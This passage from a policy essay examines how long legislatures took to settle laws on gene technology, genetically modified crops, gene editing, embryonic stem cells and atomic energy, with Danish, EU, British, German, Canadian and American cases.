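Later changes to the law loosened its restrictions. In January 1988 Christensen proposed simpler rules for large-scale experiments, the stage between laboratory research and production, because the existing procedure was slowing companies down. Parliament made that change 16 months later. During the debate, recorded in Folketinget's *2. beh. af f.t.l. vedr. miljø og genteknologi* (1989), the MP Knud Lind complained that a Danish sugar company could run field trials just across the border but faced a long examination at home. By then the authorities had used the exemption for releases in only one case, and they had not finished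 it.

In Folketinget's *Lov om miljø og genteknologi* (1991), a bill introduced that February, the government gave two main reasons for replacing the ban: Denmark had to put new European directives into effect, and officials now knew enough to judge each release on its merits. By then, researchers worldwide had carried out more than 200 release trials, about a third of them in Europe.

Denmark passed the Act of 1986 three or four years after intensive debate began in 1982 or 1983. The ban on releases never became settled law, because the government replaced it after five years. But the revision kept the Act's more general principle that officials must assess a use of gene technology before it begins.

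### What parliament did with the advice

Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, looked at Danish practice and found it very hard to identify conference recommendations that had gone straight into public policy. The sociologist Anthony Giddens, however, had written in 2007 that the conferences had "directly influenced parliamentary decisions".

Panels may have influenced at least two of parliament's decisions. The first was the 1987 decision to withhold funding. The second followed a 1989 conference on food irradiation, after which parliament adopted a policy against irradiating food, except for dry spices. It is unclear what parliament would have done in either case without a panel. Both decisions also seem to have been fairly easy to carry out, because members only had to withhold money or refuse permission.

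For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998), Joss surveyed members of parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and used a representative poll to find out whether the public had heard of the conferences. Joss concluded that citizen participation should help elected bodies assess technology but could not replace their own assessment, and that it was more likely to work where civil society was strong and articulate. The events of 1986 support the second conclusion, because campaigners had made gene technology a political issue before any panel met. Surveys and interviews are less reliable for showing influence on legislation, because politicians may sincerely remember being influenced by a report that changed nothing.

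A panel's advice can also arrive after politicians have made up their minds. Blok studied a May 2003 conference on environmental economics, which puts money values on environmental costs and benefits. The government had already embraced the approach and created an institute, headed by the statistician Bjørn Lomborg, to apply it. The panel accepted environmental economics as a useful tool if certain conditions were met, but warned that "money isn't everything". The parliamentary group on environmental policy never discussed the panel's statement. The Board's project coordinator called this lack of interest disappointing and untypical.

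Blok was more concerned about the power of experts over the panel. Nine of the 19 experts at the conference were economists, and the briefing material assumed that environmental economics would become more influential, which made it hard for the panel to reject the field outright. Yet the economists did rather badly, and a sociologist who challenged them was so persuasive that the panel's statement repeated some of the sociologist's points almost word for word. In Blok's view, public questioning made the experts reveal how much they disagreed with one another, though the repetition could also be taken as evidence that laypeople copy whoever speaks best. Blok still ranks consensus conferences among the best practical models of public deliberation.

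Klüver (1998), in *Consensus conferences and technological animals*, defended the panels more warmly. Klüver thought that laypeople could do as good a job as an ethicist, and that their conclusions had a political credibility that no single academic could have. However, the 2003 conference showed that a parliament can still ignore such advice.

Horst and Irwin question the expectation of consensus without rejecting it. They say governments often turn to public deliberation in the hope that it will make a controversy go away, and they discuss other scholars' warnings that the agreement it produces may be false. They think it would be a mistake to judge the conferences by their effect on policy alone. In their account, the panels expressed a Danish ideal that ordinary people are the best judges of the common good. They trace this ideal to the nineteenth-century priest and politician N.F.S.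 Grundtvig. It may well explain why Danes valued the conferences, but it gives countries without that tradition less reason to copy them, and it does not speed up legislation.

A panel can finish faster than a parliament can legislate because organisers set its deadline in advance and only about 15 people have to agree. Nobody can set a deadline for a parliamentary majority, which forms when enough parties, companies and voters want the same thing. A government must also find time for a bill. Even Christensen's narrow amendment on large-scale experiments took longer than a conference.

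A panel that reports before drafting begins may add up to a year to the process, while one that works alongside an inquiry may add nothing. The Danish cases provide no good evidence that a panel shortens the rest of the process. A panel probably has the best chance of influencing a decision when politicians are about to make it anyway.

### Why other countries copied the method

By the end of 1999, organisers outside Denmark had held at least 19 consensus conferences, ten of them about genetic modification in food or farming. Marris and Joly doubt that this showed a sudden enthusiasm for public participation. Genetically modified crops reached the world market on a large scale in 1996, and several governments soon faced a controversy that their normal procedures could not resolve. A conference offered them a way to end the controversy, or at least a respectable reason to delay a decision.

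In November 1997 the French government authorised the cultivation of a genetically modified maize and, in the same press release, promised a public debate on the Danish model. It would approve no other modified plants until the debate was over. Environmental groups complained that the consultation was meant to make people accept a decision the government had already made.

Britain fits this explanation less well. Its first conference, on plant biotechnology, took place in 1994, before the crops arrived, when a panel should have had a good chance to influence policy. One critic, Purdue, asked whether anyone was obliged to pay attention to the result, and others argued that the format favoured scientists' definition of the problem. The conference did not settle the matter, and five years later the British press was full of alarm about genetically modified food.

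Denmark's reputation also helped the conferences spread. A House of Lords committee visited the country for its 2000 report on science and society and praised Danish institutions for seeking consensus. By 2002 there had been about 50 conferences worldwide.

### The end of the Board

By then the Board faced political opposition in Denmark. In a New Year's speech in 2002, the new prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked a "tyranny of experts" and promised to close a number of advisory committees. The list included the Board, although its best-known method, the consensus conference, had laypeople question experts. The Board survived with less money. When Horst and Irwin wrote, its most recent consensus conference had been in 2005, and it had no plans for another.

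In a budget deal on 15 November 2011, all the parties in parliament agreed to add 300 million kroner to a research reserve and to fund part of this by ending the Board's grant, which saved about 10 million kroner a year. NOAH's *Teknologivurdering og dialog med borgere er stadig nødvendig* (2011), a protest from the environmental group that had campaigned on gene technology in the 1980s, called the Board small, cheap and important.

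On 1 February 2012, the government introduced a bill to abolish the Board (Folketinget, *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet*, 2012). The parliamentary committee that examined it recommended passing it unchanged, but praised the Board's independence and its work in bringing citizens and experts together. Members were pleased that the work would continue in another form. Østergaard, the research minister, had told them that closing everything down would cost about a million kroner more than moving it to a foundation. A private foundation then took over.

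## Rules reopened after they passed: genetically modified organisms in Europe since 1990

In 1991 Denmark replaced its ban on releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs), partly because of a European law that few Europeans had discussed. The member states of the European Community, which became part of the EU in 1993, had adopted two directives on GMOs in April 1990. In most member states, the public argument began only about six years later, when the crops arrived. Governments then stopped approving new genetically modified crops for more than five years, and the EU has rewritten its rules several times since, most recently in June 2026.

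### Two directives ahead of the crops

Officials in the European Commission's environment directorate worked on the subject for two years before the Commission proposed both directives on 4 May 1988, according to the Belgian Biosafety Server's *Biosafety worldwide*. Ministers of the member states adopted them on 23 April 1990, about four years after the work began. Each country then had until October 1991 to write them into national law.

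Companies and many applied scientists lobbied against special rules for genetic engineering. They lost, and the directives regulated organisms by the method used to make them, regardless of their traits.

Elected representatives had a limited say. The Council of the European Communities adopted *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) "in cooperation with the European Parliament", a procedure that let Parliament propose changes but let the Council's ministers overrule it if they were unanimous. Danes and West Germans had already argued about the technology at home, but the French had not. Marris and Joly write that until 1996 the French media showed very little interest, there was no significant campaign, and scientists did not visibly disagree about the risks.

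Directive 90/219 covered contained use, or work with modified microorganisms in laboratories and factories, which each country supervised itself. Directive 90/220 covered deliberate release, from field trials to the sale of seed. A company that wanted to sell a modified crop applied to one member state, whose authority had 90 days to assess it. If the authority approved, it sent the file to the Commission and the other governments. If nobody objected, the company could sell the crop in every member state. Otherwise, a committee of national officials voted on the application, and ministers voted if the committee could not agree.

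This arrangement suited a single market. It also meant that a government could have to accept a crop it had opposed.

### Thirteen votes against one

In 1994 the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy applied in France to sell Bt176, a maize that resisted insects and a herbicide. The French authorities supported the application, but seven other governments objected, and three European expert committees failed to end the dispute. When the environment ministers voted in June 1996, France was in favour, 13 countries were against and one abstained.

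The Commission still authorised the maize that December. Ministers needed a qualified majority, in which larger countries had more votes, to accept the Commission's proposal, and unanimity to change it. They reached neither, so the decision went back to the Commission.

The public had reason to distrust food regulators in 1996. In March, the British government announced that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably spread to people through beef, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. That autumn, the first large shipments of genetically modified soya arrived from the United States, mixed with the ordinary crop, so shoppers could not easily avoid it.

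France changed its policy twice in 1997. It had received the application, so it was expected to put the Commission's decision into national law. In February the government allowed the maize to be sold but banned farmers from growing it. Axel Kahn, who chaired the expert committee that had supported the application, resigned the next day. In November a new government lifted the ban and promised its consensus conference.

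Governments that disliked a crop had found three ways to delay it. They could object, which added months or years. They could invoke the directive's safeguard clause, as Austria and Luxembourg did with Bt176 in 1997, to impose a temporary national ban if new evidence suggested a risk. The country that had received the application could also withhold the final consent, which it was responsible for issuing. Most companies had applied in France because it was friendly to them. Marris and Joly explain that in 1997 and 1998 France did not process the paperwork for several crops the Commission had accepted, which kept them out of the whole EU.

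After October 1998 the EU approved no new modified crops. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and on tracing modified ingredients through the food chain. This moratorium was never enacted as law, but it worked because the five countries and their allies had enough votes to deny the Commission a majority, and the Commission was unwilling to overrule them as it had in 1996.

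### The second set of rules

The Commission was already reviewing the release directive. It published its *Report on the Review of Directive 90/220/EEC* (1996) in the month it authorised Bt176, and it proposed amendments in February 1998. Parliament now had equal power with ministers over the text. They agreed on it in December 2000, and Directive 2001/18 became law in March 2001. It limited each consent to ten years, made companies monitor their crops after sale, and required the authorities to consult the public.

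Two regulations followed in 2003. Regulation 1829/2003 moved the scientific assessment of modified food and animal feed to a new European Food Safety Authority. It also required a label on food made from a modified crop even if no altered DNA remained in it. Until then, producers had to label such food only if it differed from the conventional version. Regulation 1830/2003 made companies keep records so that officials could trace modified ingredients back to their source.

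These rules met the demands of 1999, and the halt ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved a sweet maize for import. But the governments still disagreed and hardly ever produced a qualified majority for or against a crop, so the Commission kept approving imports on its own authority. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, about six in ten people still opposed encouraging modified food, and fewer than one in four supported it.

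The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about the EU's halt on approvals. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused "undue delay" and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified food was safe, and it left the EU's legislation in place. The ruling changed little because approvals had already restarted in 2004.

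Farmers in most of the EU still could not or would not grow genetically modified crops. In March 2015, after almost five years of negotiation, the EU let each country ban their cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. More than half of the member states had used this power by that autumn. The EU continued to import genetically modified crops, mostly for animal feed.

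### Gene editing

The next dispute was about gene editing, which barely existed in 1990. It changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, often without adding any from another species. The best-known tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012. The 1990 directives had exempted older ways of causing mutations, such as exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, because breeders had used them for decades without known harm. A French farmers' union and other groups asked the courts whether the exemption also covered newer methods. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice decided that it did not, so gene-edited plants needed the same authorisation as any other GMO.

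National governments asked the Commission for a study in November 2019 and received it in April 2021. The Commission held a 12-week public consultation in 2022 and proposed a regulation on 5 July 2023. Parliament adopted its first position in 2024 by 336 votes to 238, with 41 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*. Parliament wanted labels on the products and a ban on patenting the plants. Ministers wanted neither, and negotiators settled most of the differences only in December 2025.

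Ministers adopted the compromise on 21 April 2026. Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against it, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained (Council of the European Union, 2026). According to Inf'OGM, a French website critical of GMOs, the other 18 countries had 66.59% of the EU's population. The threshold was 65%, so the regulation would have failed if one of those 18 the size of Sweden had abstained.

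Parliament approved the same text on 17 June. *NGT update*, from the trade site Food Ingredients First, reports a vote of 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions. That figure is doubtful, because the official notice, the Council of the European Union's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), contains no vote count and records only that Parliament's president declared the text approved. At second reading a text passes unless a majority of all members, about 360, votes to reject or amend it, so the reported numbers may come from a motion to reject. The rule helped the text's supporters. One amendment lost by 269 votes to 357 in a roll call, and even a narrow majority of the votes cast would not have been enough to pass it.

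The regulation divides gene-edited plants into two categories. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes category 1 as plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide cannot be in category 1. Meunier's *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg* (2026), a hostile but detailed account, explains that category 1 plants will need no risk assessment or marketing authorisation, that only the seed will carry a label, and that countries will not be able to ban cultivation. Category 2 plants stay under the GMO rules, and countries may ban them.

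The regulation has been in force since 16 July 2026, but according to the European Commission it applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then gene-edited plants are still legally GMOs, while the Commission writes the detailed rules for verifying that a plant belongs in category 1.

Austria still argues that dropping risk assessment breaches an international treaty on modified organisms and the precautionary principle, which holds that regulators should act on a serious risk before they have proof of it, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*. Meunier notes that somebody could still challenge the regulation in court. Patents may also reopen the subject, because the Commission has to study their effects within a year and, if it finds serious barriers, propose new rules where appropriate. The regulation does not cover edited farm animals or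 microorganisms, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*.

England moved faster after Britain left the EU, with an act in 2023 and detailed regulations in 2025. But in June 2026 the High Court agreed to hear a challenge to its rules, according to Bosse (2026) in *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation*. The minister had chosen not to require labels after receiving wrong advice about the power to require them.

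| Rules | Proposed | Adopted | Years between | Applied from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directives 90/219 and 90/220 | May 1988 | April 1990 | 2.0 | October 1991 |
| Directive 2001/18 | February 1998 | March 2001 | 3.1 | October 2002 |
| Regulations 1829/2003 and 1830/2003 | July 2001 | September 2003 | 2.2 | April 2004 |
| National bans on cultivation | July 2010 | March 2015 | 4.7 | April 2015 |
| Regulation on gene-edited plants | July 2023 | June 2026 | 3.0 | July 2028 |

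For directives, the last column gives the deadline for national laws, except that the 2015 directive let countries act at once.

### Would an earlier debate have helped?

One explanation for why the EU kept reopening its rules is that it adopted them before the public had debated the technology. Ministers agreed on a procedure in 1990 without finding out whether voters would accept its results, and voters first met the technology, as Marris and Joly put it, "literally, on their plates". France fits this explanation well. It had the least debate and the smoothest approvals, and then its policy collapsed within a year.

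Denmark and the United States fit this explanation less well. Denmark had its debate well before 1990 but still joined the declaration of 1999. The early debate had made Danish policy strict, but there is little sign that it had made Danes willing to accept the crops. American agencies approved modified crops under existing statutes without a major public debate beforehand, and no comparable halt followed.

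The contained-use directive provides a closer comparison. The same officials drafted it, the same ministers adopted it on the same day, and the public paid it just as little attention. Yet it stayed in force until June 2009, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 1990/219* (1990), while the deliberate-release directive lasted only until October 2002. Governments amended the contained-use directive in 1998, after a review that BioWorld describes as meant to make the rules less bureaucratic and more favourable to industry. So a law passed without public debate can survive, at least if it governs closed laboratories and leaves each country in charge of its own. The release directive allowed products into shops and let one country's approval bind the rest.

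The rival explanation is that later events would have undone any law. BSE and the soya shipments surely affected the timing and increased the alarm, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because seven governments had objected to the maize before the soya arrived. Trade conflict is a weaker explanation. In 1997 and 1998 the United States pressed for more approvals, and the WTO ruled only after the halt had ended. If anything, the threat of a complaint made governments act faster. France, for example, rushed its consensus conference because it feared the Americans would not wait.

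Gene editing fits neither explanation. No debate in 1990, however thorough, could have settled what to do about a tool from 2012. But the drafters made the problem worse by regulating the method of production, because each new method then raised the question of whether the law covered it.

Most likely, the member states disagreed from the start and the 1990 procedure hid this until they had to vote on a real crop. An earlier debate would probably have exposed the disagreement sooner, and might have led to national opt-outs in 1990 instead of 2015. Opt-outs in 1990 would have spared the EU much of the deadlock, but an earlier debate is unlikely to have made Austrians or Danes want the crops. Austria joined the EU only in 1995, so it had no part in making the 1990 law.

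### A negative lag

Public alarm in the EU as a whole can reasonably be dated to the end of 1996. Thirteen governments had voted against the maize by then, and by 1997 campaigners had persuaded food companies to promise products free of modified ingredients. The first binding rules were due in national law by October 1991, so the usual measure of lag, from alarm to rules, gives an odd result of about minus five years. This should not count as fast democratic authorization, because the public had not yet taken part. The rules made in response to the alarm applied from April 2004, a little over seven years after it.

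The law on crops that contain genes from other species took much longer to settle. The last change to its central compromise, the power to ban cultivation, came in April 2015, about 18 years after the alarm. Since then no government has seriously tried to abolish the authorisation system. Members of the European Parliament still object to individual approvals, but their objections do not bind the Commission. In 2026 they objected to a modified maize by 460 votes to 189, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 115(2) and (3)* (2026). In the later debate over gene editing, the Patriots for Europe, a right-wing group, backed the new regulation in June but told Parliament that they "remain opposed" to GMOs.

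Gene-edited plants are a censored case, meaning that the question is not yet settled. Their new rules start to apply in July 2028, so under the five-year test they cannot count as settled before July 2033, 15 years after the court ruling that reopened the question.

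## Amending an existing law or writing a new one: embryonic stem cells after 1998

The EU's dispute over gene editing began as an argument about whether an old law covered a new technique. Twenty years earlier, several countries had faced the same problem with human embryonic stem cells. On 6 November 1998 a team led by James Thomson at the University of Wisconsin reported the first lines of these cells. A line is a population of cells derived from a single embryo that keeps growing in the laboratory.

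Scientists extract embryonic stem cells from an embryo five or six days old, when it is a cluster of about 100 cells, and destroy it in the process. The cells can turn into nerve, heart muscle or almost any other tissue. Doctors hoped to use them to repair damage that the body cannot heal, such as a spinal injury. People who thought it wrong to destroy an embryo had a new reason to object.

November 1998 can serve as a common starting point because the news reached every country at once. The date marks technical feasibility, but public alarm soon followed. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Sicherstellung des Embryonenschutzes* (2002), a German bill, states that scientists, politicians and the public had increasingly debated stem cell research since 1998.

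| Country | Law in November 1998 | New instrument | Years from November 1998 | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1990 Act allowed licensed embryo research for five purposes | Regulations under that Act, in force January 2001 | 2.2 | General overhaul in 2008 |
| Germany | 1990 Act banned the derivation of stem cells but not their import | Stem Cell Act, in force July 2002 | 3.6 | Looser import rule in 2008 |
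| Canada | No statute on embryo research | Assisted Human Reproduction Act, assent March 2004 | 5.4 | Supreme Court struck down much of the licensing system in 2010 |
| United States | 1996 budget rider on federal money | President's funding decision, August 2001 | 2.8 (no comprehensive statute after 28) | New president reversed the decision in 2009 |

### One question for an existing regulator

Britain's 1990 Act created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which could license embryo research for only five purposes: treating infertility, understanding congenital disease, understanding miscarriage, improving contraception and detecting genetic abnormalities before implantation. Growing nerve cells for people with Parkinson's disease was not among them. But the Act let ministers add purposes through secondary legislation if both Houses of Parliament approved.

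An expert group under the chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, recommended doing so on 16 August 2000. Ministers laid the final regulations before Parliament on 12 December. The Commons approved them a week later by 366 votes to 174, with Labour members given a free vote, and the Lords followed on 22 January 2001. The regulations took effect on 31 January. The Christian Institute's *Human Cloning vote* quotes the three new purposes, which were to learn more about how embryos develop, to learn more about serious disease, and to apply such knowledge in treatments.

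Everything else stayed the same, including the 14-day limit and the requirements for donors' consent and a separate licence for each project. The HFEA also still had to refuse a licence if scientists could do the work without embryos. In the debate, many opponents argued that adult stem cells would serve just as well. Yvette Cooper, the health minister in charge, replied that the scientific advice was against them. She added that if adult cells ever did make embryo research unnecessary, the HFEA would stop licensing it, and Parliament would not have to act again (Hansard). The condition therefore allowed MPs to vote without first settling the scientific dispute.

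Some people thought the process too fast and others too slow. Michael Fabricant, an MP who supported the change, asked why the government had not brought in a bill. Cooper answered that Parliament had studied the issue in 1990 and had deliberately given its successors this power. The Commons had also held two five-hour debates before the day of the vote, and Cooper said nobody in the office that keeps the House's records could remember a statutory instrument receiving so much debate. By contrast, spiked's *Embryo research* (2000) asked why the decision had taken so long, when two advisory bodies, including the HFEA, had consulted on the subject by 1998.

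Both complaints fit the timetable. The regulations spent about six weeks in Parliament and took effect less than six months after the Donaldson report. Deciding whether to act had taken the 21 months before the report.

Cooper's case was weakest on cloning. Scientists hoped to make stem cells that matched a patient by putting the nucleus of one of the patient's cells into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed, the method that had produced Dolly the sheep. Cooper believed that the 1990 Act already permitted this for approved purposes, but conceded that Parliament had not envisaged it when it passed the Act. The MP Ruth Kelly pointed out that scientists would want to use the method only once Parliament had widened the purposes. Parliament can approve or reject such regulations but not amend them, so an MP who wanted to allow research on spare embryos from fertility clinics but not on cloned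 ones had to accept both or neither.

In the Lords, Lord Alton proposed withholding approval until a select committee had reported on cloning and stem cells. Peers rejected this by 212 votes to 92, according to UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2000* (2001). Mary Warnock voted with the majority, but Margaret Thatcher, who in 1990 had voted against banning embryo research, voted for the delay. According to DRZE's *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001*, a preliminary moratorium accompanied the regulations. Scientists may therefore have had to wait until somewhat after the official date.

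### Germany closes a gap

Germany's existing law was much less helpful, because it banned deriving stem cells from embryos. The Embryo Protection Act, in force since January 1991, allowed scientists to use an embryo outside the body only for a purpose that served its preservation. But the Act did not stop anyone from importing stem cells derived abroad, because stem cells cannot develop into a person and so are not embryos. Taupitz reports in *The German Stem Cell Act* that some people took the lack of a ban on imports as permission and others as an oversight.

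The gap became a practical problem in 2000, when the researcher Oliver Brüstle applied to the German Research Foundation, a public funder, for money to work on imported cells. The foundation delayed its decision after politicians asked it to let parliament decide first. The Bundestag's committee of inquiry then opposed imports, while most members of the government-appointed National Ethics Council favored allowing them for a limited time under strict rules.

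On 30 January 2002 the Bundestag considered three motions on importing embryonic stem cells. One would have banned imports entirely, one would have allowed them fairly freely, and the third, a compromise, passed by 340 votes to 265, as Lapka reports. The next day the foundation approved a project with imported cells but froze the money until there was a statute. Members introduced a bill on 27 February and passed it on 25 April by 360 to 190. They voted according to conscience, as DW's *Germany Allows Limited Stem Cell Import* (2002) notes. The Act took effect on 1 July.

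The German Act bans the import and use of embryonic stem cells, except for important research that cannot be done in another way. The exception originally covered only cell lines that existed before 1 January 2002, so that German demand could not lead anyone abroad to destroy more embryos. Scientists soon wanted newer lines, and in April 2008 the Bundestag voted by 346 to 228 (Dolgin (2008), in *Germany eases stem cell law*) to move the cut-off date to May 2007.

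The German bill had to create much of what Britain already had. It provided for a licensing authority, an ethics commission of nine specialists, a public register and prison terms of up to three years. When the sponsors introduced it, they had not yet chosen which of two federal institutes would issue the licences. Wolf-Michael Catenhusen, one of the sponsors, had chaired the inquiry into genetic engineering in the 1980s.

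Yet this extra work explains little of the difference between the two countries. The German law took effect 17 months after the British regulations. The German bill took four months from introduction to entry into force, and the British regulations took seven weeks, so the slower procedure accounts for only two or three of those months. Germans spent most of the rest arguing over whether to allow the research at all. British MPs had finished the same argument in 1990. Cooper relied on this in the Commons, saying that people who supported the existing law should logically support the regulations.

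### Canada and the United States

Canada had neither a regulator nor a settled principle. In 1989 the government had appointed a royal commission on new reproductive technologies, which reported in 1993. A bill followed in 1996 but died when the government called an election the next year. Parliament finally passed the Assisted Human Reproduction Act in March 2004. The act allowed research on spare embryos and also dealt with cloning, surrogacy and payments to egg and sperm donors. It passed more than 14 years after the commission was appointed, so the lag of 5.4 years in the table understates how long Canadians had been working on the law.

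The United States decided only whether to fund the research with federal money, and did not restrict scientists who had private money. Since 1996 Congress has attached a rider to the annual budget barring federal money for research that destroys embryos. In January 1999 government lawyers concluded that the rider did not cover research on the cells once somebody else had derived them, the same distinction that troubled the Germans. In August 2001 President George W. Bush decided to fund research only on cell lines that already existed. Congress passed bills to widen the funding in 2006 and 2007, and Bush vetoed both. President Barack Obama reversed Bush's policy by executive order in March 2009.

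A president can act about as fast as the British Parliament did, but the next president can undo the decision just as fast. American policy is still open to change. In January 2026 the NIH stopped reviewing new lines for its register of lines eligible for NIH funding, and asked the public whether newer methods could replace embryonic cells. The agency said that few people were submitting new lines, and the 503 it had already approved remained usable (NIH (2026)). The International Society for Stem Cell Research warned that the pause could stall decades of work, according to BioNews' *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, applauded the review in its *Public Comment* (2026). Congress has still not passed a statute on the research itself, 28 years after the first cells were derived, so the case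 is censored.

### When an existing law does not help

The timing in the four countries is consistent with the idea that existing law saves time. Of the three that legislated, Britain, whose law permitted the research, was the fastest. Germany, whose law banned it, came second, and Canada, which had no law, came last. But three countries are too few to establish that existing law saves time, and Britain's later experience complicates the pattern.

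In January 2004 the government announced a review of the whole 1990 Act. It held a public consultation in the second half of 2005, published a White Paper in December 2006 and submitted a draft bill to a committee of both Houses in May 2007. The final bill entered the Lords that November and received royal assent on 13 November 2008. Most of it took effect in 2009, and the last secondary legislation followed in April 2010. The overhaul took almost five years to reach royal assent and more than six to complete, even though the HFEA already existed and the government intended to keep the Act's basic principles.

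The number of questions seems to explain the difference. Ministers had to decide who the legal parents are when a same-sex couple has a child by assisted reproduction, what children could learn about donors, how long clinics could store embryos, and whether scientists could mix human and animal material in an embryo. They also proposed replacing the HFEA with a larger regulator, but the HFEA remained. The bill spent about a year in Parliament, slightly longer than the original bill did in 1989 and 1990. However, there was little urgency. The Department of Health's *Memorandum to the Health Committee* (2014) describes the 1990 Act as still fit for purpose when the review began, so the case is weak evidence of how fast Parliament could have revised it under pressure.

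Mitochondrial donation is a better test, because the question was narrow and Parliament had granted the necessary power in advance. Mitochondria are small structures that supply cells with energy, and a mother can pass on faulty ones to her children. Doctors hoped to prevent this by using part of an egg or embryo from an unaffected donor. The 2008 Act let ministers permit the treatment by regulations, but the government promised to wait until the technique seemed safe and effective. Researchers asked for the regulations in 2010. An expert panel reviewed the evidence and called for more experiments. The HFEA ran a public dialogue that reported in March 2013, and the department opened a consultation on draft regulations in February 2014. Parliament approved the final version a year later.

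That single question took about five years, roughly as long as the general overhaul had taken to reach assent. So a delegated power can cut the parliamentary stage from a year to a few weeks, but it doesn't speed up the experiments or the consultation that come first. The stem cell decision went faster partly because ministers were only authorizing research, whereas mitochondrial donation was a treatment that would produce children, which gave them good reason to wait for evidence.

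### The 14-day limit and embryo models

Delegated powers also extend only as far as the original legislators chose. British ministers can ask Parliament to extend the purposes of research or to revise the definition of an embryo, but the 14-day limit is fixed in the Act, and changing it would require a new Act. In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, proposed a maximum of 30 days, with shorter limits for individual projects that did not need that long.

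The 14-day limit has lasted since 1990, but its survival doesn't prove that the compromise was durable, because for most of that time the limit didn't restrict scientists' work. When Parliament adopted it, nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for 14 days. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor observes that scientists started calling for an extension once it began to seem feasible to go further, and doubts that the rule was ever a moral constraint. Some MPs had predicted in the 1980s that researchers would ask for more time. Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist, welcomes the proposed extension because so little is known about the period between 14 and 30 days, when organs begin to form. An extension would keep the Act's central permission, so the law would still count as settled by the test used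 here, though opponents of embryo research would be unlikely to agree.

Scientists can now also grow embryo-like structures from stem cells. In Britain, a voluntary code of practice covers this work. An article on PoliticsHome argues that Parliament should distinguish these models from embryos in law, because otherwise a minister or court could apply the existing embryo rules to them if public opinion turned against the research. According to the article, a similar reading of existing law has already effectively halted such work in Australia.

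## Laws passed within about a year of a crisis: atomic energy and thalidomide

British ministers took about two years to settle the stem cell question, using powers Parliament had already given them. Congress has twice written a major new law in less time. President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, five days short of a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments rewrote American drug law. President John F. Kennedy signed them on 10 October 1962, less than a year after the sedative thalidomide was withdrawn from sale in West Germany and three months after it became a scandal in the United States. In both cases, officials or senators had begun work on the law before the public was alarmed.

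### A bill drafted before Hiroshima

The American government started planning a law on atomic energy while the bomb was still secret. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime science, helped write a first proposal in July 1944. In May 1945 the secretary of war set up a secret Interim Committee to advise on the bomb and what should follow it. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted a bill. Minutes of the Interim Committee (1945) show that its members discussed the draft on 19 July, three days after the first atomic test and 18 days before Hiroshima.

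The draft gave Army and Navy officers four of the nine seats on a new commission. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians on it. Royall replied that Congress would probably act sooner if the military had a strong presence. Conant was also uneasy about the commission's sweeping powers over university research, and Bush thought the censorship provisions were too broad. Scientists raised much the same objections in public that autumn.

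By 10 September, according to the Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945), Senator Brien McMahon had introduced a bill for federal control of atomic energy and a ban on private exploitation, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg had proposed a joint committee to study the subject. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the administration's bill on 3 October. On the same day, in *Special Message to the Congress on Atomic Energy*, Truman (1945) urged Congress not to postpone a decision. One reason he gave was that many of the people who ran the bomb plants were preparing to leave, largely because they did not know what the national policy would be.

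### The scientists' campaign

May's committee held one day of hearings, on 9 October. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Bush and Conant now testified alongside General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, that the commission needed its sweeping powers. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb disagreed. They feared that the Army would go on running nuclear research in peacetime, because the commission's full-time administrator and deputy could be serving officers. They also objected to the penalties for security breaches, which by this account went up to ten years in prison.

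The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how Leo Szilard and others responded to the one-day hearing on the bill. They called the hearing a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", went to Washington to meet members of Congress, and founded a federation with a small office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a trade union federation supported them. May agreed to a second day of hearings on 18 October. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that his committee had received a flood of protests and begun overhauling the bill. Vandenberg held it up in the Senate, and Truman eventually dropped it.

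A special Senate committee under McMahon then started again. It spent most of November and December learning nuclear physics from scientists, and on 20 December McMahon introduced a new bill for a commission of five full-time civilians. Truman (1946), in *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, asked for an all-civilian commission and praised the hearings for helping the public understand the problem. Two weeks later, news broke that Soviet agents had been stealing atomic secrets through Canada. Senators toughened the section on information, changing its title from "dissemination" to "control", and added a committee to represent the armed forces. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June without a recorded vote, and the House passed its version on 20 July by 265 votes to 79.

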